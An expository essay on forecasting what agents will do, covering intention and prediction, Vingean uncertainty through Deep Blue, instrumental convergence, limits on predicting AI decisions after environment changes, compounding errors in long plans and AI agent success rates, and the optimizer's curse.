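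Intentions and predictions also go wrong in different ways. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a comparison from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. Suppose both lists include tea, but the basket contains coffee. The detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper should keep his list and swap the coffee for tea. In Anscombe's words, the shopper's mistake is "not one of judgment but of performance". She makes an exception for failures that come from a false belief about how to do something or whether it is possible. For example, if the shopper went to a shop that doesn't sell tea, he misjudged where to buy it.

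The passenger's forecast is like a detective's list written in advance. If the car arrives at the station by mistake, the passenger has predicted wrongly and must revise his forecast, while his friend can keep his intention and turn the car round. A prediction can also be false when the intention succeeds, as when the passenger predicts that they will take the ring road and his friend reaches the airport through the tunnel. Someone who predicts that a beginner will lose to a grandmaster is right when the beginner fails to do what he intends.

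An agent's goal does not include side effects that the agent merely foresees, so a prediction about those side effects can be false even when the agent succeeds. In an example from *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a man bombs a prison wall to make a hole in it and foresees that people will die. He has not failed if those deaths never happen.

The friend's statement on Monday, "I'll drive you", can turn out false. The contents page of Anscombe's *Intention* separates two ways this can happen. The speaker may be lying, or he may have the intention and not carry it out. The passenger gets no ride on Friday in either case, but was wrong on Monday about the friend's goal only if the friend was lying.

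An observer can also use evidence that the agent has reason to set aside. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White imagines a friend who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that it would be better to save it or repair his house, but points out that anyone who knows him would make the same prediction. White finds something wrong with this attitude because the friend is speculating about a matter that is his to decide, whereas his acquaintances are free to speculate about it.

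White accepts an argument by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi that the probability of choosing an option is no help in deciding whether to choose it. Someone who thinks he will probably stay in bed can still get up, and the prediction gives him no reason to do either. But the argument applies only to the choice he is making now. A person who predicts that he will say something cruel to his mother, because he knows how their conversations usually go, may decide not to ring her on Mother's Day. So the passenger could ask his friend how often he oversleeps, as well as whether he is coming on Friday.

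### Three factors in the forecast

Michael Bratman's 1987 account of planning gives the passenger some reason to expect that Monday's intention will last until Friday. For Bratman, an intention is an attitude that controls conduct, and people tend to keep it without reconsidering and use it to work out what else they need to do. Once the friend has decided to drive, he doesn't ask himself each morning whether he should. He turns down a lunch that would clash with the drive and makes sure there is petrol in the car. Bratman argues that this stability is useful because it lets people decide in advance for occasions when they will have no time to think, or will think badly, and because it lets them coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

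Marušić and Schwenkler think this role in planning supports the strong view. In their example, Petra intends to be in Paris in February and arranges to meet friends there, which would be puzzling if she considered it an open question whether she would go. But people often make plans around things they aren't sure of. In the same paper, Petra fears an airline strike and avoids hotel bookings she couldn't cancel.

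Bratman rejects the strong view. In one of his examples, he intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but doubts that he will, because once he is on his bicycle he is likely to ride home on autopilot. If that happens, he has neither changed his mind nor tried and failed. An observer's forecast therefore needs three factors, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(success) = P(intention kept) × P(acted on, if kept) × P(succeeds, if acted on)

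Suppose there is a 90% chance that the friend will still intend to drive on Friday, a 95% chance that he will then set out, and an 80% chance that he will reach the airport in time if he does. The forecast is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.68

Together, the numbers leave almost a one-in-three chance that the drive will fail, though each looks fairly reassuring on its own. In 10% of cases the friend changes his mind. In 4.5% he still intends to drive but forgets or oversleeps, and in 17.1% he sets out but doesn't arrive in time. These percentages are invented, and a real forecast would need measurements of how often people fail to do what they intended.

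If the friend truthfully confirms on Friday morning that he is still coming, the forecast rises to 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. Once the car is moving, it rises to 80%. The 80% must be the success rate of drives that have begun, because otherwise the passenger would count cancelled drives twice.

The product is the chance that the passenger reaches the airport because his friend acted on his intention, but the passenger might get there anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to skip breakfast and does so because he forgets about it. He ends up doing what he intended, though not intentionally. Similarly, if the passenger would find a taxi in time in half the cases where his friend never set out, his chance of reaching the airport would be about 76% rather than 68%.

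Some intentions are conditional. In an example from Marušić and Schwenkler, Annie intends to go to a party if Marko comes along. If Marko stays at home and Annie does too, she has not changed her mind. An observer who recorded this as an abandoned intention would underestimate how reliably she keeps her intentions. To predict whether Annie will go, the observer should separately estimate the chance that Marko will go.

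The chance that the friend will drop his intention belongs to uncertainty about his goal over time, and the chance that a drive will fail once it has begun belongs to uncertainty about success. The chance that he will never set out is harder to place. The simplest answer is to count it under success, because a friend who sleeps through his alarm still has the goal of driving to the airport. He then has a 76% chance of success if he keeps his goal. Marušić and Schwenkler's treatment of forgetting supports this, because they group memory lapses with strikes and volcanic eruptions as things that can prevent someone from carrying out an intention without showing that he held it weakly.

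Marušić and Schwenkler treat temptation differently. If Annie thinks that she may end up staying in to watch Netflix, they say that her intention is weak. When the friend hears his alarm and stays in bed, it can be hard for an observer to tell whether he failed to act on his intention or gave it up. Marušić and Schwenkler also leave open what to say about someone who knows that he is forgetful and does nothing to guard against it. If the friend often oversleeps and hasn't set an alarm, the passenger could reasonably doubt that he was ever settled on driving. Counting all such failures as changes of goal would raise the chance of a change from 10% to 14.5% without altering the forecast.

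Some philosophers raise a further difficulty by denying that intending and acting are separate stages. Thompson holds that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, even if they have made almost no progress. If so, the friend's drive is in some sense under way on Monday, and oversleeping on Friday interrupts it much as a puncture would. Davidson, by contrast, thinks people can intend to do something without having taken any steps towards it. Whichever is right, it helps the passenger to estimate the chance of oversleeping separately from the chance of heavy traffic, because he can reduce only the first by ringing his friend on Friday morning.

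## Predicting the result without predicting the steps

With a map and some time, the passenger could learn the city's roads and begin to guess his friend's turns. A club chess player facing a far stronger opponent can't learn enough during the game to predict her opponent's moves, but she can be more certain of the result than if they were equally matched.

### Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. With a score that close, the result would have been hard to predict. If Deep Blue had played a club player, almost anyone could have predicted that it would win.

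But the club player could not have predicted Deep Blue's moves. If she could, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making the move she predicted it would make in each position. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the general claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones when a task is too complicated for perfect play.

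The principle takes its name from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had in mind a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its moves to build a program that played better than they did. They still understood how it chose its moves, and they knew it would try to win, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. Arbital calls the observer's position *Vingean uncertainty*. As a program gets stronger, the observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win.

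People could explain the moves of early, weaker chess programs by pointing to tendencies such as moving the queen a lot. According to the Future of Life Institute, such explanations stopped working as programs improved. A human master trying to predict a modern program's move can now do no better than guess which move is best.

The principle doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because most adults know how to play it perfectly and no opponent can play better. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that even this game becomes complicated if the real task is to beat a human opponent, because a player might bribe or distract them.

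Someone with enough time could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its calculations on paper, as a reader of the page on Vinge's principle objects. But the same calculations would let her choose those moves herself, so anyone who can predict Deep Blue's moves this way can also play as well as it does. The principle concerns what an observer can predict with the time and computing power she has.

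### RandomBlue

Being unsure of the steps normally makes people unsure of the result. Arbital uses a thought experiment to show why Deep Blue is different.

Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the club player writes down a probability for every legal move. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and she could give each one 5%. These probabilities would be well calibrated, since exactly one of the 20 moves will happen, but they would reflect no knowledge of chess. She can do better by giving more probability to moves that look strong.

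Suppose she instead plays an opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities she would have given Deep Blue's possible moves in the same position. If she thought there was a 30% chance that Deep Blue would castle, RandomBlue has a 30% chance of castling. Her forecast of the next move in any position is therefore the same for both opponents, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

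RandomBlue's only knowledge of chess comes from her, and it uses that knowledge less well than she does because it plays the move she thinks best only some of the time. Suppose that on every turn she gives a total probability of 10% to moves that look like blunders. RandomBlue's chance of playing none of them in 40 moves is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. On average it will play four, and most of them will be real blunders.

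By the same arithmetic, she expects Deep Blue to play about four moves that look like blunders to her. But when it does, she concludes that she has probably misjudged the move. Suppose Deep Blue gives up its queen for no reason she can see, and that only 5% of sacrifices that look like this one are sound. She thinks Deep Blue would play a sound one 60% of the time and an unsound one once in a thousand times. Before the move, she gives it a probability of

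0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.031

Once Deep Blue has played the sacrifice, the probability that it is sound rises from 5% to 0.030/0.031, or about 97%. RandomBlue also plays the move 3.1% of the time, but it does so whether or not the sacrifice is sound, so the probability stays at 5%. She should therefore become more pessimistic about her chances if Deep Blue plays the move, but more optimistic if RandomBlue does.

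Arbital explains the difference by how Deep Blue chooses its moves. When it makes a move that surprises an observer, it has rated that move above every alternative, including the one she expected. The expected move may have been worse than she thought, but the surprising move also beat all the others, so it is probably much better than it looked.

An observer with unlimited computing power could not hold both forecasts. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each calculated given the moves before it:

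P(game) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × P(m₃ | m₁, m₂) × …

The probability that her opponent wins is the sum of this product over all the games the opponent wins. Her forecasts of both opponents' moves are the same, so if she also chooses her own moves in the same way against both, the sum is the same. She should therefore give Deep Blue the same chance of winning as RandomBlue.

She doesn't notice the conflict because there are far too many games to add up. She forecasts the result from knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it, not from her forecasts of the moves. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* similarly says that even an observer with a probability for each of Kasparov's choices also has to know that he is trying to win.

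With unlimited computing power, she could remove the conflict by working out which moves are good and giving them nearly all the probability. A RandomBlue that drew its moves from her new forecasts would play about as well as Deep Blue, and so would she.

### From the goal to the result

The club player's forecast that Deep Blue will win rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Deep Blue's goal is to win this game.
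2. If it pursues that goal against this opponent, it will achieve it.
3. It will pursue the goal until the game is over.

If all three premises are true, the game will end in a win for Deep Blue. None of the premises is about a particular move. *Belief in Intelligence* lists the goal and the driver's competence among the things the passenger needs to know, but leaves out the premise that the driver will keep pursuing the goal.

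The forecast follows from three premises, so it can be wrong only if at least one of them is false. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 15%, whether or not the premises are independent, so the forecast is at least 85% likely to be right. At 1% each, it would be at least 97% likely to be right.

Someone might object that this argument depends only on the agent's track record. The commenter who compares Kasparov with a thermostat, under *Belief in Intelligence*, writes that Kasparov's record shows he can defeat ordinary masters, which lets us predict that he will. One could go further, leave out the goal, and say that Deep Blue will probably beat this player because it has beaten similar players before. That seems right for one more game under the usual conditions, and an observer who had counted enough past games would gain little from thinking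 about goals.

The goal matters when the situation is new. Suppose Kasparov plays a child and decides to let her win. Someone who knew only his record would be almost certain he would win, while someone who also knew his goal would be almost certain he would lose. His record is still evidence for the second premise, that he can bring about the result he wants, because a player who can see which moves win can usually see which ones lose. But it isn't evidence of which result he wants.

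We can also infer an agent's goal from its past actions. Arbital suggests that if we can compactly describe what those actions have brought about, we can take that to be the goal and expect more of the same. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Aiming at the Target* applies this idea to new settings. Suppose we have seen a process push many different systems towards the same narrow target. If we then find it at work in an unfamiliar system, where it could reach a state closer to that target, we can predict that it will get there even if we don't know how.

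The prediction depends heavily on what the agent is able to do. Years of winning at chess would not show that Deep Blue could win at draughts, even if someone gave it that goal.

The commenter who brought up Kasparov's record also gives an example in which he had no record of the people involved. Several readers of a blog had announced that they would meet on a Saturday. He didn't know where they would set out from or how they would travel, but he predicted that the meeting took place and that most of them were there. He says he used only their stated goals, but he must also have relied on some experience of how often people who announce such plans turn up. He still needed their stated goals to predict where these people would be that Saturday.

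### Vingean agency

The club player needs to know Deep Blue's goal because she can't calculate its moves. In 2022 Abram Demski, who proposed the example of the randomly turning driver, used the term *Vingean agency* for a kind of agency that depends on the observer being in this position.

In his example, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows, and possibly more. He can't predict what she will do, so he can only narrow his expectations by asking what would be good or bad for her goals. If he knows that she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. He has little need to track her beliefs separately from his own, because he expects hers to be right wherever they differ.

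Suppose Bob then comes to understand more than Alice does and can predict everything she will do. He no longer learns where the cheese is by watching her, and he can predict her turn to the left from how she works, without considering its purpose. For Bob, she no longer has Vingean agency, although she behaves exactly as before. Demski says that ants have very little Vingean agency for him, because he already understands how they find the food in his house. Most of the time he still thinks of them as simply finding the food, because it saves effort.

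This is not obviously a problem for the idea. Someone who could track every molecule around a helium balloon could predict its rise without the concept of density, but density would still be a good concept. Demski's worry is about the standard mathematical theory of agents, expected utility theory. It describes agents from the point of view of someone who already knows every choice they would make, and he thinks this leaves out an important part of what makes them agents. He compares this to trying to understand entropy in physics without any notion of uncertainty.

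The loss is small for a forecaster. When Bob can predict Alice's every step, she still wants the cheese, just as the stock market was still there for Dennett's Martians, but knowing her goal no longer improves his predictions.

### When the environment changes

Demski's Bob can use his own beliefs because he assumes that Alice's are at least as good. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an observer who cannot assume this once the environment has changed. The observer knows what an AI system is trying to maximise and that it takes the action it expects to do best. He has also seen what each action leads to in one environment, and he knows that the AI's expectations there are correct. The paper calls such an AI *grounded* in that environment.

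They call the AI *weakly predictable* after a change if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if he can rule out all but one. The two are equivalent when the AI has only two actions to choose from.

Their main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, here called the tablet and the injection, and tries to make as many patients as possible do well. Blood pressure also affects the result. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. The injection works for all of them and the tablet for half. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients, so overall the injection works for 60% of patients and the tablet for 40%.

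The hospital now wants to use the AI for people who also take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The injection worked better for patients whose blood pressure was already good, but it may not be the better choice for everyone taking the drug, because those patients may also have been fitter or differed in other ways. Nobody has seen how the remaining 60% respond to either treatment once the drug has improved their blood pressure.

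Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the patients that fit all the earlier results. In one, the injection works for two-thirds of the remaining patients and the tablet for none. In the other, the tablet works for all of them and the injection for none. Before the change, an AI would have behaved the same whichever model it had learned. The table shows the share of all patients who would do well after the change.

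| What helps the remaining patients | What the AI believes helps them | AI's choice | Patients who do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Injection | Injection | 80% |
| Injection | Tablet | Tablet | 20% |
| Tablet | Tablet | Tablet | 80% |
| Tablet | Injection | Injection | 40% |

An observer who trusts the AI to know how these patients respond can predict that 80% will do well without knowing which treatment they will get, which is a case of Vingean uncertainty. If the observer knows only that the AI was right about the original environment, they can predict neither the treatment nor the result, because competence in that environment does not establish the second premise of the argument for the new one.

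Theorem 1 in the paper gives the exact conditions under which an observer can rule out an action when a change fixes some variable at a known value. In the medical example, let p be the share of patients who already had good blood pressure, a the injection's success rate among them and b the tablet's. At worst, the injection works for none of the remaining patients and succeeds in a × p of all cases. At best, the tablet works for all of them and succeeds in b × p + (1 − p). The observer can rule out the tablet if

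a × p > b × p + (1 − p)

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and p = 0.4, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, so he can't. He could if more than two-thirds of the patients had already had good blood pressure. The smaller the share of cases that the change affects, the more he can infer from past behaviour. When the condition fails for every pair of actions, there are always two models that fit everything he has seen but imply different best actions.

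Theorem 3 covers a change that the AI knows has happened but whose nature is completely unknown. For example, the AI might learn that something different determines blood pressure at a new hospital, but not what it is. The observer then cannot rule out any action, no matter how long he has watched the AI.

Prediction is harder still without some of the assumptions. In the original example, the AI might expect the injection to do anything from 40 percentage points worse than the tablet to 80 points better. If the AI's picture of the original environment may be slightly wrong, the range in one of the paper's calculations widens to between 55 points worse and 88 better. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has its own idea of health. If the observer knows only that when a patient does well by the official measure, there is at least a 90% chance that the AI's measure agrees, the range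 could run from 64 points worse to 82 better. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the range covers every possibility.

These results concern what an observer can prove, so every model that fits the data counts, even one a doctor would find implausible. A forecaster who thinks some models are more likely than others can still assign a probability to each treatment. He can also narrow the range by watching the AI in several environments, or by using knowledge of how blood pressure, fitness and recovery affect one another.

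### What the goal leaves open

Even an observer who is certain the agent will succeed may know little else about what will happen. Deep Blue achieves its goal equally well by winning in thirty moves or in sixty. When a goal includes a deadline, as catching a flight does, the observer can predict that the result will come before the deadline, but not how long before.

Knowing an agent's goal is also not enough to predict what varies among the end states that satisfy it, including most side effects. In chess, a player who correctly predicts her defeat can't predict which pieces she will have left, though this hardly matters to her.

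This can matter a great deal in medicine. Before the second drug came into use, the AI gave everyone the injection. It worked for every patient with good blood pressure, so none of them would have done better on the tablet. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients, or 20% of all patients. These may be the same people, or the tablet might have helped a different 20%, for whom the injection failed. The AI achieved its goal equally well in both cases, but anywhere from 0 to 20% of all patients would have done better on the tablet.

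Bellot and colleagues derive limits of this kind on what an AI may believe about the harm its decisions do. Watching the AI reveals even less about its fairness. They count a decision as fair if, in the AI's own model, a person would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. They prove that the AI's behaviour can never show either that it intends to be unfair or that it is close to fair.

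How much side effects can vary also depends on what the agent can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but she knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. If a robot with arms had the same goal, she would have to consider that possibility too. Greater ability can make the intended result more predictable and the side effects less so, because the agent has more ways to reach its goal. Some of them may rely on facts the observer has never heard of. Arbital compares this to someone in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner.

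An observer can predict a side effect when every workable plan produces it. For example, a passenger knows that the drive will burn petrol whichever road the driver takes.

### Means shared by many goals

The same reasoning lets an observer predict some of an agent's means without knowing its goal. In another example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine and don't know its purpose. They see metal pipes and guess that the builders needed a hard material that would keep its shape. They also see superconducting cables, which they guess carry electricity efficiently from one part to another. They can recognise the machine as the work of intelligent designers because so many different purposes would need energy. Arbital calls this idea *instrumental convergence*.

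The formula for summing over possible goals shows how means can be more predictable than ends. Suppose an observer considers 100 goals equally likely for the aliens, and 95 of them require electricity. She gives each goal a probability of 1%, but she gives 95% to the aliens generating electricity somehow. She has 6.6 bits of uncertainty about the goal but 0.3 bits about whether they will generate electricity.

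This doesn't conflict with Vinge's principle, because she is predicting a broad class of actions. She expects the aliens to include some way to carry power around the machine, but she could not draw the wiring. Similarly, the club player can predict that Deep Blue will try to keep its king safe, but not which move it will use.

Her estimate can only be as accurate as her list of goals. She also has to assume that the aliens know how to generate electricity and have no better source of energy. Because so many goals require electricity, seeing the aliens use it reveals little about which goal they have. If the cables rule out the five goals that need no electricity, the probability of each remaining goal rises from 1% to 1.05%.

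## Why capable planners still fail

Garry Kasparov wanted to beat Deep Blue in 1997 but lost the match. An able agent that keeps its goal can still fail because it believes something false, overlooks a better plan, makes a mistake carrying out its plan, meets an event the plan did not cover, or faces someone trying to stop it. To estimate the agent's chances, an observer needs to know which of these are likely, because greater ability helps a lot with some and very little with others.

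### Five causes of failure

Early planning programs left out most of these problems. According to Pryor and Collins in *Planning for Contingencies*, such programs assume that the planner knows the starting conditions completely, that every action has a predictable result, and that nothing changes unless the planner changes it. If all this were true, nobody would need a plan like "try taking Western Avenue, but if it's blocked use Ashland".

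A driver takes Western Avenue because he wrongly believes it is open. Drivers who know the city well make this mistake less often, and careful drivers check the traffic reports before they leave. But if a lorry overturned two minutes ago and it isn't in the reports yet, even a very intelligent driver will get stuck.

A planner can also miss a better plan without believing anything false. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) describes a doctor whose patient is in pain and may have an allergy. If the patient has no allergy, pills will cure the pain and surgery is not an option. If he has the allergy, surgery will certainly work, but pills may not. Suppose one such patient in five has the allergy, and pills help half of those. A doctor who gives everyone pills cures 90% of the patients, while one who thinks to test for the allergy first can cure them all.

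If no test existed, thinking harder would not help. The doctor would know that some treatment works for this patient but not which one, and could do no better than 90%. But greater ability can help a great deal when the problem is too little thought.

An agent makes an execution error when it carries out a step differently from what the plan required. A driver who knows he needs the next exit may drive past it while talking to his passenger. Practice makes such errors rarer but seldom eliminates them, and a plan with hundreds of steps gives the agent hundreds of chances to make one.

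Some failures come from chance events that the plan did not cover, though knowing more about the world makes some of these events predictable. Pryor and Collins call a result uncertain when it depends on conditions that the planner can neither knowingly perceive nor deliberately affect. Their example is a drinks machine that sometimes fails to deliver, and they point out that someone who understood the machine might be able to predict when it would fail. A puncture that surprises a driver may likewise not surprise the mechanic who saw his worn tyre last week.

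A plan can also allow for chance without predicting the outcome. Someone who wants a coin lying heads up can toss it and turn it over if it lands tails. This plan always works, even though nobody can predict the toss. Fervari and colleagues hold that an agent knows how to reach a goal only if it knows that its plan will work, which is as strict as Werner's standard for planning. By that standard, the friend doesn't know how to get to the airport, because he has no plan that would work in an earthquake.

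Cassandra, the planning program that Pryor and Collins built, also looks for plans that are guaranteed to work. This requires assuming that the program has information about every source of uncertainty and every possible outcome. People rarely know this much, and Alnazer and colleagues' scale of uncertainty ends in total ignorance, which collecting more data cannot remove. Preparing for rare events also takes time and money. A driver who carries one spare tyre rather than two has not planned badly, even if he eventually misses a flight because of it.

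The remaining cause is opposition. If two bidders want the same house, at most one of them will get it, however well they both plan.

A single failure can have several causes. The driver on Western Avenue had a false belief, but he may also have overlooked a plan that began with turning on the radio. With enough ability, an agent could stop missing better plans and make very few execution errors. But it still could not learn facts that nobody can find out in time, prepare for every accident or reliably beat an opponent as good as itself.

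### Long plans

The chance of completing a plan is the product of the chances of its steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded. If the steps are independent, earlier successes make no difference to later steps. If each step also has the same probability p of success, and the agent never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing n steps is

P(success) = pⁿ

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, it makes one mistake per 100 steps on average. Its probability of completing all 100 without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

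To find the length of plan that an agent can complete with probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with a 99% chance of completing each step can finish a plan of about 69 steps half the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it can only take on plans of up to 10 steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula from the same assumptions. It notes that because errors build up, small improvements in single steps can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent completes, though people often see this buildup as bad news for long tasks. If p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, the length completed half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. This happens because, when errors are rare, the length is almost inversely proportional to the error rate.

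Catching mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. Suppose an agent catches and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes before they do any harm. A step then ruins the plan only if the agent makes a mistake and fails to repair it, so

P(success) = (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r))ⁿ

If the agent repairs nine mistakes in ten, the chance that a step ruins the plan falls from 1% to 0.1%. The agent's chance of completing 100 steps is then 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

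| Mistakes repaired (p = 0.99) | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 |
| Half | 61% | 138 |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 693 |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 99% | 6,931 |

This calculation assumes that repairs take no time. Suppose the friend's drive has 100 steps, each wrong turn adds eight minutes, and he has 20 minutes to spare. He can make two wrong turns and still catch the flight, but not three. He will make at least three on about 8% of drives, and then he will miss the flight even if he corrects every one. Some mistakes also can't be repaired. In another of Pryor and Collins's examples, someone trusts a forecast of sunshine, leaves their umbrella at home, and doesn't have it when it rains.

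How quickly the agent notices a mistake matters too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems built on language models, uses a model in which an error contaminates the work and later ruins the task unless the agent recovers first. Suppose an error has a 5% chance of ruining the task at each later step. If the agent also has a 5% chance of recovering at each step, it will recover from half its errors. To recover from nine in ten, it needs a 45% chance at each step. In the study's model, long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects and recovers from errors.

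This way of counting steps describes a plan better than it describes steering a car, because a driver can use feedback to correct small deviations continuously, before they become separate mistakes.

### Whether the steps are independent

If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, how often they all succeed depends on how their failures are related. If the failures are independent, all 100 steps succeed about 37% of the time. If the steps always fail together, they all succeed 99% of the time. If exactly one step fails on every attempt, and each is equally likely to be the one, they never all succeed.

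An agent's errors may not be independent, because one mistake can make the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, editing computer code through a program called SWE-agent. It eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% after a failed edit. These figures don't show that the failed edit caused the later trouble, since failures would also cluster if some code were harder to edit. Sinha and colleagues tested for causation by planting errors in language models' earlier answers. This made later answers worse, except in models that reason at length before answering.

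Differences between agents can also make steps look dependent. Suppose half of all drivers never make a mistake, while the others make one at 2% of steps. The average step succeeds 99% of the time, as before. The perfect drivers always complete 100 steps without a mistake, and the others do so 13% of the time, so an observer who can't tell them apart should expect 57% of drives to succeed rather than 37%.

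The observer can also learn from the drive which kind of driver he is with. At the start, the next step has a 1% chance of going wrong. After 100 steps without a mistake, he can be 88% sure that the driver is perfect, and his estimate of the chance that the next step goes wrong falls to about 0.23%, even though neither kind of driver has become more careful.

This possibility complicates the evidence about AI agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a human. He based this on results from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. If an agent completes one-hour tasks half the time, it should complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time and four-hour tasks about 6% of the time.

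Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task, and found that it fell for every model. The shape of the curve depends on a number k, which is 1 for a constant rate and lower for a falling one. It was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans. If h is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t on this curve is

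P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

With k = 0.6, the agent that completes half of the tasks that take a human one hour would complete 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% if its failure rate were constant. It would do worse on short tasks, completing 74% of fifteen-minute tasks rather than 84%.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that these curves don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. As with the two kinds of driver, the failure rate might be constant within every task but higher in some tasks than in others. An agent tends to fail sooner on hard tasks, so the longer it has lasted, the more likely it is that its task is easy. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

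According to Zhao, an analysis of METR's data found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs of the same task, the agent succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs were independent, the expected figure would be about 60%. This suggests that the result depends largely on something about the particular agent and task that stays the same between attempts. An observer who has seen an agent complete a task should therefore put its chance of completing that task again above its average success rate for tasks of that length.

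Zhao also uses repeated runs to study whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, the chance of succeeding in both of two attempts at a one-hour task should equal the chance of completing one two-hour task. If the rate falls as the agent works, the single task with the same chance of success should be at least two hours long, and if the rate rises, at most two hours long.

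In METR's first dataset, the equivalent task was less than twice as long for all five of the most advanced models. Taken at face value, this is evidence against a falling failure rate. In a later dataset, the result depends on how human completion times were measured. The test also assumes that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length, and that the start of a long task resembles a short task. Zhao concludes that the failure rate may rise within tasks, or that human completion time may only loosely measure how hard a task is for AI. Settling this would require experiments that vary the length of the same task.

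### Choosing the plan that looks best

Before setting out, the friend might compare ten routes and estimate his chance of arriving on time by each. Suppose each route really gives him a 60% chance. His estimates are right on average, but each contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. He picks the route with the highest estimate, which will usually be one he has overestimated. On average, his estimate for that route will be 75%.

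Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They calculated how much people should expect to overestimate their chosen option when all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The overestimate averages 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, and 1.54 with ten. The friend's estimate for the route he chooses therefore averages 0.60 + 1.54 × 0.10 = 0.754. He hasn't made a bad choice, since no other route was better, but he will be late more often than he expects.

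*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that an agent can't, on average, underestimate the plan it chooses. Let A be the plan the agent chooses and B the plan that is truly best, which may be the same one. The agent's estimate for A was at least as high as its estimate for B, but A's true value is no higher than B's, so the agent overestimates A by at least as much as it overestimates B. The error in B's estimate averages zero because B wasn't selected based on that estimate, so the agent can't underestimate A on average.

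The effect is smaller when some plans are clearly better than others. If three routes have true chances of 50%, 60% and 70%, and the errors are the same size as before, Smith and Winkler's figures imply that the friend picks the best route 73% of the time. Their original paper put the average overestimate in such a case at 0.22 standard deviations, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 after a reader found an error in their simulation. On average, the route he chooses would appear to give him a 72% chance but really give him about 67%. That is still better than the 60% he would get by picking a route at random.

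Errors that affect every plan equally don't cause the problem. If the friend underestimates the traffic everywhere, he overrates every route, but this doesn't change which one he picks. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options. The estimate for each is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the decision maker chooses an overestimated option. If the errors are always the same, the chance is only 50%, and the estimate of the chosen option is right on average.

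A plan with several decisions can be affected at each one. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, considers someone who will face one of several situations and must choose between two options in each. If they value the whole plan by averaging the estimates for the better-looking option in each situation, they overestimate it. The errors don't cancel out, because each choice favours an estimate that is too high.

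The problem grows when every stage has to succeed. Suppose a journey has three stages with two options at each, and every option really has a 60% chance of success. The whole journey then succeeds 22% of the time. If the traveller estimates each option with the same error as before and chooses the better-looking one, each stage appears to have about a 66% chance of success, and the whole journey 28%.

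Large organisations make the same mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines methods that use past data to decide who should receive which treatment, offer or placement. In these methods, a statistical model often both chooses the policy and estimates how well it will work. The paper identifies 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from such policies, and all but two used a model's predictions to estimate those gains.

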